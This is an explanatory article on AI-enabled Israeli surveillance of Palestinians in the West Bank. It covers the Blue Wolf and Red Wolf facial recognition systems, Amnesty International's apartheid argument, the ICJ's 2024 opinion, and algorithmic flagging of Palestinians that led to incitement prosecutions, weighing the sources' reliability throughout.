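# AI-enabled Israeli surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank

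## The Blue Wolf phone app and the Wolf Pack database

Israel's military and security services use facial recognition and other automated tools to watch Palestinians in the West Bank, which Israel captured in 1967, has held under military occupation since, and officially calls Judea and Samaria. Soldiers use one of these tools, a phone app called Blue Wolf, to photograph Palestinians and look them up in an army database.

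The army's power over a Palestinian depends partly on where that person lives. The Oslo Accords of the 1990s divided the West Bank into three zones. According to Amnesty International's *Erasing anything Palestinian* (2026), the Palestinian Authority has full civil and security powers, at least on paper, in Area A (18% of the land) and only civil powers in Area B (22%). Israel keeps full control of Area C (about 60%). Settlers and Palestinians live under separate legal systems, according to Crisis Group's *Sovereignty in All but Name* (2025), and Israel can use checkpoints to close the roads between Palestinian enclaves at will. The army still uses military orders from the first days of the occupation against Palestinians, as Human Rights Watch's *Born Without Civil Rights* recounts.

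Hebron is unusual because Israeli settlers live inside the city. Under a 1997 agreement, the Palestinian Authority runs most of the city, while the Israeli army controls the part called H2. H2 surrounds a shrine holy to both Jews, who call it the Cave of the Patriarchs, and Muslims, who call it the Ibrahimi Mosque. Some 33,000 Palestinians and around 800 settlers live in H2, according to Amnesty International (2023). The settlers have their own roads and do not have to use the checkpoints that Palestinians must pass through.

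Soldiers at checkpoints inspect Palestinians' identity cards. Palestinians also need a permit to work in Israel or in a settlement, and the army, the police or the Shin Bet (Israel's internal security service) may have restricted an individual's movements.

Facial recognition ties a face to such a record. The software turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. It then scores how similar two lists are, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. In a one-to-one check, the software compares a face with the single identity that the person presents. The crossings into Israel work roughly this way. In 2019, the NPR reporter Daniel Estrin watched labourers stare at a small camera until a light turned green. In a one-to-many search, the software compares the face with every profile in a database.

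A search produces more false matches as the database grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. With 1,000 profiles, about one search in a hundred would return a stranger. With 100,000 profiles, each search would return one false match on average, and with 3 million it would return thirty. A higher match threshold would reduce these numbers, but the software would also miss more people who are in the database.

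### From the photograph to the signal

Blue Wolf became widely known in November 2021 through a report in The Washington Post. The newspaper interviewed two former soldiers and also used accounts that they and four other recently discharged soldiers had given to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group of army veterans that opposes the occupation and collects soldiers' testimony. Not every part of the report is based on all six soldiers' accounts.

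A soldier on patrol who stops someone opens the app and scans the barcode on the person's smartcard, or the person's face if they have only an ordinary identity card. This account comes from a lieutenant in the Civil Administration, the army body that handles Palestinians' civilian affairs, in 2021 testimony to Breaking the Silence. Scanning a barcode is a plain lookup that needs no facial recognition, so only face scans carry the risk of a false match.

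When the app finds a profile, the phone flashes a colour: red to arrest the person, yellow to detain and green to let pass. Five soldiers described this, and the Post obtained a screenshot. Ori Givati of Breaking the Silence gave AFP a fuller account, published in Jordan News as *Israeli forces use data collection program, facial recognition in Hebron*. Givati said that on yellow, the soldier holds the person while consulting a superior. If the search returns nothing, the person is not yet in the system, and the soldier collects the missing data. The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend (2023), in *Algorithmic State Violence*, gives the colours slightly milder meanings, with red for detention and yellow for a delay. She did fieldwork in Israel and the West Bank, including Hebron, in 2021 and 2022.

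The accounts also differ on how much the soldier learns. The lieutenant described "very very basic information" about whether the person has permits and whether there are restrictions. Goodfriend also lists addresses and employment records. Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names*, from March 2022, lists the details soldiers enter, including age, residence, vehicle licence plates and contacts with other people. The system may store much more than it displays on a phone, or the soldiers may have used different versions.

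The Blue Wolf app gives patrols a pared-down copy of a larger database, Wolf Pack, which runs only on desktop computers in more secure places. One former soldier with personal knowledge of Wolf Pack told the Post that it holds a profile of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. The soldier called it the army's secret "Facebook for Palestinians". Amnesty International gives a similar description, listing places of residence, family members and whether the Israeli authorities want someone for questioning.

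The Post's report does not explain how the army arrives at the security rating. Facial recognition only identifies someone, while the colour on the screen depends on a judgement made earlier by a person or a program. According to the lieutenant's testimony, the phone systems show which body imposed a restriction (the Shin Bet, the police or the army's operations branch) but not why. A person can therefore be harmed by a wrong match or by a correct match to a record that is wrong, and the soldier holding the phone has hardly any means of noticing either error.

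Settlement guards have a separate app, White Wolf. The lieutenant said its users are the Border Police at crossings and the civilian security coordinators, who are settlers appointed by the Defence Ministry to run a settlement's security. When a Palestinian labourer arrives at the gate, the guard scans the labourer's identity card to check for a work permit and any restrictions. Settlers have no power to detain anyone. Besides the lieutenant's testimony, the military itself acknowledged White Wolf in a right-wing Israeli publication in 2019.

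The army also has a network of fixed cameras in Hebron, which it calls "Hebron Smart City". In 2020, an article on the army's website described cameras and radars there that could "recognize any movement or unfamiliar noise". One former soldier told the Post that the cameras can sometimes see into private homes. At the city's checkpoints, face-scanning cameras that are part of a system called Red Wolf identify people before they show a card. Nadav Weiman, then deputy director of Breaking the Silence, told AFP that the army had also integrated the street cameras into Blue Wolf. If that is right, the database can be used to recognise people whom no soldier has stopped, as well as to check cards quickly.

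### Filling the database

The army filled its database of faces by sending soldiers out to photograph Palestinians with phones. One former soldier, whose unit patrolled Hebron in 2020, told the Post that the unit's task was to collect as many photographs as possible in a given week, on patrols that often lasted eight hours. Children tended to pose, but elderly people, especially older women, often resisted, and the soldier described photographing people by force as traumatic. Units across the West Bank competed for prizes such as a night off. Most units collected hundreds of pictures a week, but one soldier's unit was ordered to collect at least 1,500.

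Other testimony shows how much depended on the commander. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that the order was "Collect ten faces". The sergeant photographed young men, but not the shopkeeper or the old woman outside her house. With women, the unit photographed the card, not the face. The sergeant said that nobody ever refused, because "They can't say no." Goodfriend quotes another soldier, who recalled that some people said they were unwilling, but that an assertive squad commander would photograph them anyway.

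Soldiers used the word "match" for a photograph paired with an identity number that the soldier enters by hand. In another testimony to Breaking the Silence, a soldier described making these matches at a checkpoint as teaching the system, and said that the battalion held a competition over who could enter the most new names.

The first sergeant also said that before an arrest, the unit would type the wanted person's name and identity number into Blue Wolf to see their photograph. If the person had never passed a checkpoint or a camera, there was no photograph, and the soldiers did not know what the person looked like. This use partly explains why the army wanted pictures of people it had no current interest in, since it could not know in advance whose photograph it would need.

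By late 2021 the push for photographs had slowed, according to one of the Post's sources. It had picked up again in at least some units by March 2022, when Haaretz reported that soldiers at checkpoints and guard posts had to enter the details and photographs of at least 50 Palestinians per shift before their commanders would relieve them. A group of combat soldiers protested. One told the newspaper that the quota had made the database their main mission, at the expense of protecting the public. The commanders repeated the order. Soldiers attributed the quota to a competition within Central Command, the army's headquarters for the West Bank, over which unit could upload the most.

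The Haaretz report helps readers judge how far to believe the other accounts. Breaking the Silence campaigns against the occupation, and its witnesses are mostly anonymous. The group says it has interviewed more than 1,400 soldiers and cross-checks all facts with other eyewitnesses or the archives of human rights organisations. NGO Monitor's *Breaking the Silence (Shovrim Shtika)*, a profile by an Israeli research group hostile to many such organisations, dismisses some of the group's charges as "anonymous and unverifiable hearsay". That criticism has some force against details that rest on one person, such as the contents of Wolf Pack or the figure of 1,500. It has much less force against the existence of Blue Wolf or the drive to fill it, because the army mentioned the app in a recruitment brochure in June 2021 and the soldiers who complained of quotas in 2022 spoke to Haaretz directly.

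The military has confirmed little else. It told the Post that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life, and that it could not comment on operational capabilities. It did not specifically address the newspaper's questions about facial recognition. Four months later, it gave Haaretz a similar reply but also mentioned "efforts to reduce the harm" to the fabric of Palestinian life.

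### Tirza's case for biometrics, and life in Hebron

Dany Tirza, a retired general, has made an argument for biometrics that the spokespeople left out. He planned the route of Israel's separation barrier in the West Bank and later founded a biometrics company, so he has a financial interest in the technology. He told Goodfriend in February 2022 that during and after the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the army had relied on a crude profile in which any single man between seventeen and twenty-five could be a terrorist, especially one from a refugee camp. Soldiers strip-searched such men at checkpoints and stopped them in the street, but they still missed attackers. Then people who did not fit the profile carried out a wave of "lone wolf" attacks. Tirza said biometrics were a way "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone."

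Part of this holds up, and the best evidence is the Civil Administration lieutenant's testimony. Before Blue Wolf, the lieutenant said, a patrol that wanted to check someone called the company's operations room, which asked the brigade, which asked the district liaison office. This took twenty minutes to half an hour. The lieutenant once saw a platoon commander at the Gush Etzion junction aim a weapon at a man who was walking from a supermarket to get a lift. There had been three attempted stabbings at the junction in three months, and the commander, who didn't have Blue Wolf, was waiting for word on whether the man could go on. A scan would probably have spared the man from having a weapon aimed at him during the wait.

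But Tirza's claim requires fewer stops, not just shorter ones. The army can leave harmless people alone only after it has learned who they are, and it began finding out by stopping people it had no reason to suspect. "We don't need suspicious signs in order to take photos," one soldier said. A defender of the system could fairly answer, at least in principle, that this is a one-time burden and that the stops will tail off when everybody is on file.

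Residents' evidence suggests otherwise. In 2023, about three years after the first photographs, the Hebron activist Issa Amro said that soldiers still regularly stopped him, his friends and his family to photograph them with Blue Wolf, Jordan News reported in *Israel is increasingly relying on facial recognition*. Amro is a prominent critic of the army, so soldiers may stop him more often than they stop other residents.

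Goodfriend's other witnesses were not activists, though Amro introduced her to at least one of them. A mother of six whom she calls Samira had army cameras on her roof from early 2021. Soldiers could reach the roof only through her living room, and they came in without warning whenever a camera needed a reboot or an update. Once, when nobody was home, they took the door off its hinge. Soldiers had entered the house before the cameras went up, Samira said, "but only every so often". She had started keeping her hijab on indoors. A neighbour, Amahl, told Goodfriend that soldiers had cut down the oak that screened her patio and put up a camera facing her front door. Her son hung a tarpaulin to block the view, and the army removed it the next day.

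These accounts concern the fixed cameras more than the phone app, and Goodfriend tends to treat the two as one system. The accounts are still relevant to Tirza's claim, which was about biometric surveillance in general. A camera captures everyone who walks past it, and in Samira's case it also led soldiers to enter the house. Yaser Abu Markhyah, a father of four in the same part of Hebron, told the Post that he no longer let his children play in front of the house. He said his six-year-old daughter had once dropped a teaspoon from the roof deck, and soldiers soon arrived to cite him for throwing stones.

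Blue Wolf also makes mistakes. Amro told Goodfriend about a thirteen-year-old girl whom the app marked as a security threat on her way home from school. The army held her for five hours. The account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the software misidentified her or matched her to the right profile with a wrong rating. Either error would count against the promise to find the right people.

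There is very little evidence on whether biometrics have prevented attacks. When Goodfriend pressed Tirza for specific benefits, he answered in general terms. As she points out, Blue Wolf did not stop a series of attacks inside Israel in the spring of 2022, but that is weak evidence about how many attacks there would have been without it.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Recent coverage describes the app as still in use. In November 2026, Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, wrote in the present tense of soldiers scanning faces with Blue Wolf at West Bank checkpoints, but the source she links to dates from April 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, from the same week, summarised a Guardian investigation, which reported that soldiers in the West Bank use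 special phone apps to collect images and that a military department known as Rolling Stone keeps an extensive database of photographs of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The summary does not connect that database with Wolf Pack. The military told the newspaper that it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs.

Israel uses image-analysis software called ImiSight to spot changes on Palestinian land and then justify demolitions, according to researchers and activists cited in a September 2026 Al Jazeera article, which also ran as Dominican Republic Post's *Israel weaponises AI for West Bank demolitions* (2026). According to the article, Israel first used the tool against Bedouin villages in the Negev desert. Its account of the tool's move to the West Bank comes from the Turkish outlet PalDigital. Neither the military nor ImiSight had yet replied to Al Jazeera.

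Peace Now, an Israeli group that monitors settlements, had raised the prospect more cautiously a year earlier. *The government is establishing a new enforcement unit*, from September 2025, described a request for 21 posts to set up a West Bank unit within the Israel Land Authority. The authority's land protection division already had AI tools for detecting encroachments, and Peace Now wrote that these "may also be used" by the new unit. By then, Israel was demolishing more than 1,000 Palestinian structures a year in the West Bank for lack of permits.

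## Red Wolf at Hebron's checkpoints and Amnesty's "Automated Apartheid" report

Checkpoint 56 stands on Shuhada Street in Hebron, between H2 and the part of the city that the Palestinian Authority runs. Palestinians who live on the H2 side pass through it to reach work, school, doctors and most shops. Amnesty International researchers who visited in May 2022 found a high barrier with two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside. Amnesty published their findings in *Automated Apartheid* (2023), which brought the name Red Wolf to wide attention.

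The fullest account of a crossing comes from a soldier who worked at a Hebron checkpoint, though not necessarily this one, and later spoke to Breaking the Silence. About ten cameras inside photograph everyone who comes in. The software looks for a match and displays the face on the soldier's computer. If the person passes often, the result turns green before they show a card. The soldier still does a security check, then presses a button that releases the turnstile. Anyone who tries to walk straight past gets stuck and has to come back.

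If the software does not recognise the face, the soldier types in the person's identity card number. Green again means the person may pass. Yellow means "unidentified, unknown, something like that", and the soldier phones the army division or the local liaison office for instructions. Red means the soldier locks the turnstile and calls for someone to arrest the person. Jordan News instead reports that yellow means the person should be stopped for questioning, which is closer to its meaning on Blue Wolf phones.

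Nearly everyone came up green. The soldier had never seen a red result and had "never really had a yellow", which the soldier put down to a computer bug. The soldier said wanted people were not idiots and used gaps elsewhere. The soldier sent back only people who had no identity card with them, which could have been done without cameras.

### Enrolment, corrections and refusals

The army began collecting images of faces for Checkpoint 56 in 2019, according to humanitarian workers and residents who spoke to Amnesty. Soldiers first expelled everyone who did not live in the area, including relatives staying with residents. They then summoned residents to the checkpoint, some of them several times, and took several photographs of each. A former humanitarian worker, identified by the pseudonym Ahmed, said that the authorities already had such records from people's identity cards. Residents who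 refused lost access to their homes, and the system later enrolled them without their knowledge.

Red Wolf can do this because its cameras photograph people whether or not they have registered, and a soldier can later attach an identity number to a photograph. Amnesty International describes this as training and optimising the algorithm. The soldier describes it more modestly: "You match a face to a picture on the computer." That sounds like adding labelled photographs to the collection that the software searches, which would improve its results without changing the underlying program. Errors could also get in this way, since a soldier who attached the wrong number would give one resident another's record. The battalion's competition rewarded the number of new names rather than their accuracy.

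Two residents confirmed that soldiers often no longer needed to see an ID card. Safaa, a single mother in the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood, said soldiers told her who she was before she had shown any papers. Hamad had also passed without showing his documents. The system was quick for them, but Issa Amro, the Hebron activist, said crossings stopped whenever the technology failed, Jordan News reported.

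Refusals are harder to trace to the software. Eyad, who had lived in H2 for 13 years, said soldiers could tell a resident that their name was not in the database, and the resident then could not go home. Amnesty presents this as an effect of facial recognition, though a name can be missing from a list without any camera, and the army has let only registered residents into Tel Rumeida since 2015. The cameras do seem to have left soldiers less room for leniency. Two activists recalled that bored soldiers used to let residents through when they half recognised them, but residents could no longer count on that.

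Soldiers said the photographs would make crossing easier. The first sergeant who collected faces with Blue Wolf in 2020 told subordinates the same thing, but called it "lies" when speaking to Breaking the Silence. The sergeant believed the army's real purpose was to get residents into its databases so that it could control them.

### How many witnesses there are

Amnesty started with desk research in October 2021 and made field visits in May and June 2022. Its researchers interviewed 21 people in person, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. They also spoke to five outside experts and used soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence. Volunteers checked 39 videos from social media and found 15, all from East Jerusalem, in which security forces detained Palestinians and appeared to use surveillance technology. The team mapped cameras in East Jerusalem on foot but judged a similar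 survey of Hebron too dangerous for its staff.

Amnesty's account of how Red Wolf works relies on three military witnesses, a commander whom it quotes at length and two others who independently corroborated the commander's account. Five people also told Amnesty they suspected that facial recognition was used to control their passage. After the report came out, New Israel Fund, which funds Breaking the Silence, published an interview with a Red Wolf operator, but it appears to be another translation of the commander's testimony and should not count as a fourth witness.

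Three soldiers' testimonies are limited evidence for the inner workings of a military system, and the dates are inconsistent. Amnesty's methodology chapter has the soldiers serving in early 2022, and its summary says that witnesses encountered the "new" system that year. But the footnotes date the commander's testimony to 2020. The first sergeant, who also served in 2020, mentioned Red Wolf by name, and UN humanitarian staff had recorded facial recognition at six fortified H2 checkpoints by 2019. The system is probably older than Amnesty's summary implies. Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2023), the press release for the report, calls Red Wolf "experimental", although soldiers had used it for about three years.

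This earlier evidence makes it hard to doubt that the checkpoints had facial recognition. A visitor to Hebron also recalled, in WNYC's *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*, that residents said soldiers had begun to recognise them before they showed a card. The visitor said a soldier later confirmed that facial recognition had expanded there.

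The connection between Red Wolf and the army's other databases is less certain. In its chapter on Hebron, Amnesty infers a "high likelihood" that Red Wolf shares data with Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf, since all three show similar information. In the legal chapter, however, it states as fact that Red Wolf draws data from both systems and feeds data back to them. Kawash (2023) interviewed Amnesty about the research for *‘The system learns to recognize you’* and learned that the team could not examine the software up close, for reasons of access and security.

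Amnesty also decided at the outset not to approach Israeli officials, citing the risk of leaks and the danger to its researchers. It wrote to the Israeli government on 19 April 2023 and had received no answer when it published on 2 May. That gave Israel thirteen days, while the Dutch company TKH Security, whose cameras the report discusses, had more than three months. The army might well have refused anyway, since it told reporters that week that it could not discuss such capabilities. Still, a longer deadline would have done Amnesty little harm and removed an easy objection.

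### Hikvision and TKH Security

Amnesty could not establish who supplies the facial recognition software, but it identified the makers of some cameras. According to the report's methodology chapter, these cameras are in both Hebron and East Jerusalem, but the findings document them only in East Jerusalem. Israeli police there run Mabat 2000, a camera network in and around the Old City that Amnesty describes as capable of facial recognition.

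The researchers photographed cameras in the street and compared the photographs with manufacturers' catalogues. They found a TKH Security camera on police equipment near Damascus Gate and, in the Old City, dozens of cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland supplied a list of at least 37 Hikvision devices in the Silwan neighbourhood, some operated by the police and some by settlers. Hikvision markets several of the matching models as able to recognise faces or to classify people and vehicles, and Amnesty feared that the police had connected such cameras to Mabat 2000.

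TKH Security's chief executive replied that the company had no direct business relationship with Israeli security forces and no access to the devices or their data. It had sold through an Israeli distributor, Mal-Tech, but had done no business with it since 28 August 2019. The company did not answer Amnesty's questions about why that relationship had ended or what checks it made on how customers used its products. Neither Hikvision nor the two companies' Israeli distributors replied.

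A photograph of a camera can identify its manufacturer but not the software that analyses its images. TKH's answer is also consistent with the camera at Damascus Gate, because a distributor could have sold it before 2019. But Amnesty's complaint does not depend on a direct sale. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should also look for harm connected to their products through business partners, and Amnesty concluded that neither firm had done so adequately.

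### From facial recognition to apartheid

International law defines the crime of apartheid as inhuman acts committed within an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another, with the intention of maintaining that regime. Amnesty concluded in 2022 that Israel's treatment of Palestinians met this definition, and its 2023 report argues that facial recognition helps to maintain the regime.

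Amnesty International's argument begins with the database, which holds records only on Palestinians. An occupying army's obvious reply is that it governs the Palestinians and not the settlers, who are citizens of its own state, so it would naturally keep separate records. Amnesty accepts that the law of occupation allows, and sometimes requires, an army to treat the two populations differently, but says this permission lapses when the difference serves to maintain apartheid or contributes to war crimes. Although citing apartheid here assumes what Amnesty is trying to prove, the point about war crimes avoids this circularity because Amnesty can point to the settlements, which international law prohibits whatever one thinks about apartheid.

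Amnesty adds that only Palestinians have to use the checkpoints in H2. Israel justifies this on security grounds. The army tightened restrictions there in 2015, during a wave of stabbings and attempted stabbings of soldiers and settlers. The Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians under occupation, allows "measures of control and security" that are necessary as a result of war. This defence is awkward for Israel, which has long argued that the West Bank is disputed rather than occupied and that the convention does not formally apply there.

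Amnesty replies that the settlers' presence is illegal, so their protection cannot justify restrictions on their neighbours. That argument is not enough on its own, because settlers are also civilians, and Amnesty itself writes that a state must protect everyone under its control from violence. But a duty to protect people does not determine who should bear the restrictions. The government could move the settlers out of Hebron, or the army could make them queue at the same turnstiles. Palestinians now bear nearly all of the restrictions. The UN humanitarian office found that closures on Shuhada Street turned a five-minute walk into one of about three kilometres. However, those closures did not need facial recognition and would remain if the army stopped using Red Wolf.

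Amnesty's privacy argument rests on human rights law, which permits surveillance that has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Amnesty holds that one-to-many facial recognition can never pass this test because it collects the faces of people nobody suspects of anything. NGO Monitor's *Amnesty’s War on Israel Joins Its War on Technology* objects that the report erases the terrorism behind Israeli policy and that technology allows less intrusive security. The first objection is unfair, since Amnesty mentions the stabbings and discusses the security case, though only briefly. The second deserves more attention. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the military similarly said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" while trying to minimise harm to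 Palestinians' routine.

Neither the army nor Amnesty says how many attackers Red Wolf has caught or how many people it has wrongly held up, figures that would matter to a reader who rejects Amnesty's absolute rule. The one operator who has described the screen in detail never saw a red result and thought that wanted people avoided the checkpoint. The checkpoint may deter attackers by forcing them to take another route, but the turnstile and the armed soldier could be as responsible for that as the cameras. The army could also use a milder check, comparing each face only with the card that the person presents and then deleting the picture. Such checks, which Amnesty left outside its report, would confirm identity without a growing archive of faces. So the case that Red Wolf is necessary looks weak, even if the checkpoint itself is justified.

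The last step, from discrimination and mass surveillance to apartheid, depends on the 2022 finding about the whole regime. The Times of Israel notes that Israel denies all accusations of apartheid. Israel's defenders say that it distinguishes between people by citizenship and security risk, not race. Evidence about Red Wolf cannot settle that dispute, but someone who sides with Israel can still conclude that the system discriminates and invades privacy. Amnesty's evidence supports those narrower charges much better than the charge of apartheid.

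Amnesty's recommendations go beyond Hebron. It asked Israel to stop identifying Palestinians by facial recognition, end the system of closures and dismantle the settlements. It asked other governments to suspend arms supplies to Israel and to ban the sale and use of facial recognition for identification, including by their own police. The call for a ban is part of a worldwide campaign, so Amnesty would have opposed Red Wolf even if it had also been used on settlers.

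### The International Court of Justice in 2024

In July 2024 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territories was unlawful. It also found that Israel's restrictions on Palestinians amounted to systemic discrimination, and that Israel's laws and measures kept settlers and Palestinians almost completely separate. These findings were part of an advisory opinion, which carries legal authority but does not bind states.

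The court held that this separation breached Article 3 of the convention against racial discrimination, in which states condemn "racial segregation and apartheid" and undertake to eradicate both. The court did not say which it had found. Its president, Nawaf Salam, and Judge Dire Tladi wrote separately that Israel's conduct was apartheid. Judge Georg Nolte doubted that the material before the court proved the special intent that apartheid requires. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde was the only judge who voted against answering the request.

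The opinion concerned the occupation as a whole and did not rule on Red Wolf. It does strengthen Amnesty's argument about the settlers, because the court held that Israel could not justify treating Palestinians differently by citing the need to protect illegal settlements. The opinion did not settle whether the term "apartheid" applies, as some judges supported using it and others were unconvinced. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejected the opinion and said that Jews were not occupiers in their own land.

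### The rules inside Israel

The Israeli government also holds Israelis' faces in a database, but under terms set by the Knesset, Israel's parliament. A 2009 law created the biometric database used for identity cards and passports. After years of public argument, the Knesset decided in 2017 that citizens could keep their fingerprints out of it, but not their photographs. A privacy law reform that took effect in August 2025 classes biometric data as especially sensitive, though security agencies still have wide exemptions.

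Police use of facial recognition in the street has had a weaker legal basis. In September 2023 a committee of ministers backed a bill to let the police use such cameras in public places. Supporters presented it as a response to killings in Arab towns. By then the police had been running the Mabat 2000 camera system for more than two decades in East Jerusalem, where Israel applies its own civil law. There too, surveillance began before the legislation, and Palestinians were again the first people affected.

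Palestinians in Hebron live under military orders and, unlike Israelis, cannot vote against the people who make the rules. They can petition Israel's Supreme Court, but it is hard to challenge a system that the army will not discuss. "There is no influence we can have on the system," an activist with the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements told Amnesty International.

### Red Wolf in 2025 and 2026

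Little new information about Red Wolf has become public since 2023. The November 2026 reports about Palestinians' photographs on Amazon's servers suggest that the army is still interested in facial recognition, but they do not establish whether Red Wolf still runs at Checkpoint 56 or whether its pictures were among those uploaded. It is also unclear how widely the system was used. New Israel Fund wrote in 2023 that the army used it in Hebron "and elsewhere in the West Bank", while Amnesty had documented it only in Hebron.

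## Predicting attacks from social media, and arrests for incitement

On 3 October 2015 a young Palestinian, Mohanad Halabi, stabbed two Israelis to death in Jerusalem. Over the next year Palestinians carried out about 340 attacks, mostly with knives and sometimes with cars. *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel* (Chorev, 2017) reports that 39 victims and 160 attackers died. The attackers' average age was 21, and most took no orders from any organisation, so there was no cell to infiltrate and often no earlier record to check.

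Yossi Sariel was then an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command. He later led Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. In a 2021 book, he recalled going "from funeral to funeral" and wrote that some attackers did not know a day beforehand what they would do. An officer who served under him told +972 Magazine that his answer was "tracking everyone, all the time" (*Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, August 2025). Another source who worked in the unit said that "suddenly, the public became our enemy".

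The Shin Bet also built a prediction tool, which *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (Ramati, 2025) dates to January 2016, when it was activated. Nery Ramati, who used to defend Palestinians in the military courts, took the army as far as Israel's Supreme Court to get data for this doctoral thesis. Gilad Erdan, then public security minister, described a third effort, in which a team from his ministry, the Justice Ministry and the Shin Bet searched social media for likely attackers. There were probably several algorithms, although press reports tend to describe only one, and it is often unclear which of them picked out a particular person.

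### How the system flags people

The fullest official account comes from an intelligence officer who briefed journalists at an army base in July 2016. Haaretz obtained a recording for a 2017 investigation, which AURDIP, a French academics' group, republished as *The Facebook arrests*. The officer said dozens of intelligence officers had studied the early attackers, interrogated some of them and drawn up three or four general profiles. The likely attacker was under 25 and came from one of a few villages or neighbourhoods that had produced about half the attacks. Around 40% of attackers had personal troubles, such as family conflict or a forced marriage, and the officers presumed these attackers saw martyrdom as an honourable form of suicide. The profiles also drew on social media posts, any security record and the activities of close relatives.

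Software compared people with these profiles, and officers met almost daily to decide what to do about those it flagged. "You still need an analyst," the officer said, since the army could not arrest every suicidal sixteen-year-old from a village with a history of attacks. Erdan gave a similar account in *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* (2018), an Associated Press story published by Inquirer. He said his team's algorithms weighed violent posts together with age, home town and other evidence, and that "the algorithm leads you to suspect someone."

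Officials have therefore confirmed the system's existence, the kinds of data it uses and the role of human analysts. Other details come from reporters and advocates. Al-Shabaka's *Surveillance of Palestinians and the Fight for Digital Rights*, a Palestinian policy brief from October 2017, says that the program watched tens of thousands of young people's Facebook accounts for words such as *shaheed* (martyr), Al Quds and Al Aqsa. openDemocracy's *The Israeli algorithm criminalizing Palestinians for online dissent* adds that the army monitored relatives, friends, classmates and co-workers of Palestinians whom Israel had recently killed. These claims are plausible, but Al Quds is the Arabic name for Jerusalem, so the word would be useless as a signal by itself. Israel's military censor cut passages about how the system works from the Haaretz investigation. The army called the article inaccurate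 but did not respond when asked to identify any errors.

In a little over a year, the system identified some 2,200 Palestinians at various stages of deciding on or planning an attack, Haaretz reported in April 2017. The army and the Shin Bet arrested about 400 of them. Israel gave about 400 more names to the Palestinian Authority, whose forces arrested and warned those people. Neither side is reported to have arrested the remaining 1,400 or so.

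Israel's best example is a 17-year-old girl from a village near Jenin. In March 2016, Border Police stopped her taxi on the way to Tapuah Junction, where there had been many attempted attacks, and found a knife on her. The briefing officer said the system had flagged her because she was having problems with her parents and might have been depressed. She had no known tie to a militant group, so older methods might well have missed her.

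### Sohaib's case

Ramati came across the system by accident. On 25 February 2016, in a military court near Ramallah, a family he did not know asked him to represent their 19-year-old son, Sohaib, whom the army had taken from his home five nights earlier. The police had questioned Sohaib once, asking whether he was planning an attack, which he denied, and whether a certain Facebook page was his, which he confirmed.

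The indictment charged Sohaib with incitement for five posts that praised dead attackers. Each post had between five and twenty likes. Sohaib had forty Facebook friends, most of them apparently relatives, and he also posted pictures of sports cars. The only witness listed was the policeman who had questioned him. Ramati had expected to find a witness who had accused Sohaib of planning something.

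When Ramati asked for the release of his client, Sohaib, the judge looked through the file and said it was "an artificial intelligence case". He said he had already had a few that week because the Shin Bet now used artificial intelligence to find the next terrorist. Then he noticed the prosecutor staring at him, dropped the subject and kept Sohaib in custody.

Ramati was Sohaib's lawyer and wrote this account in 2020, four years later, so the dialogue may not be exact. But the procedure he describes matches what Maurice Hirsch, the chief military prosecutor in the West Bank until 2016, told Haaretz. Hirsch said prosecutors had to exhaust the options for criminal prosecution before using administrative detention, which is renewable imprisonment without charge or trial. If there was enough evidence of incitement, they charged the person with that, even when they really suspected the person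 of planning an attack.

The court therefore never has to examine the prediction. Sohaib could dispute whether his posts were incitement, but he had no way to disprove the suspicion that had brought soldiers to his home, because it was not among the charges.

### Incitement in military and civilian courts

Military Order 1651 defines incitement to include any attempt to influence public opinion in the West Bank in a way that "may harm public peace or public order". It also covers published praise or support for a hostile organisation. The maximum sentence is ten years, as Human Rights Watch notes in *Born Without Civil Rights*. In Israel's civilian courts, praise for an act of terrorism is generally a crime only if there is a real possibility that it will lead to one, and the maximum sentence is five years. Both systems formally require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it is much easier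 to prove that a statement may harm public order than that there is a real possibility it will lead to an act of terrorism.

Hirsch compared someone who likes a post to a listener nodding along to a speaker in Hyde Park, and said that someone who shares it comes closer to being the speaker. Al-Shabaka says that charges and long sentences were more likely when a post was popular, but Haaretz found that some defendants had fewer than 50 friends and some posts had as few as two likes.

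Few defendants challenge the law at trial. Ramati gives the military courts' conviction rate as 99.7%. According to Haaretz, most people arrested on suspicion of incitement spent between six and 18 months in detention, and those who were indicted were released through plea bargains. Even an innocent person has a strong reason to plead guilty if waiting for a verdict could mean months in custody.

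Some of the posts called directly for violence against Israelis. Others quoted the Quran or mourned the dead. Soldiers killed Arif Jaradat, a 23-year-old with Down syndrome, in May 2016, and two months later they arrested his brother Hiran. Interrogators showed Hiran a picture of Arif that he had posted and asked whether he wanted revenge. He said no. His indictment listed 33 posts, none of them a picture of Arif. Most were about martyrs, and two supported violence.

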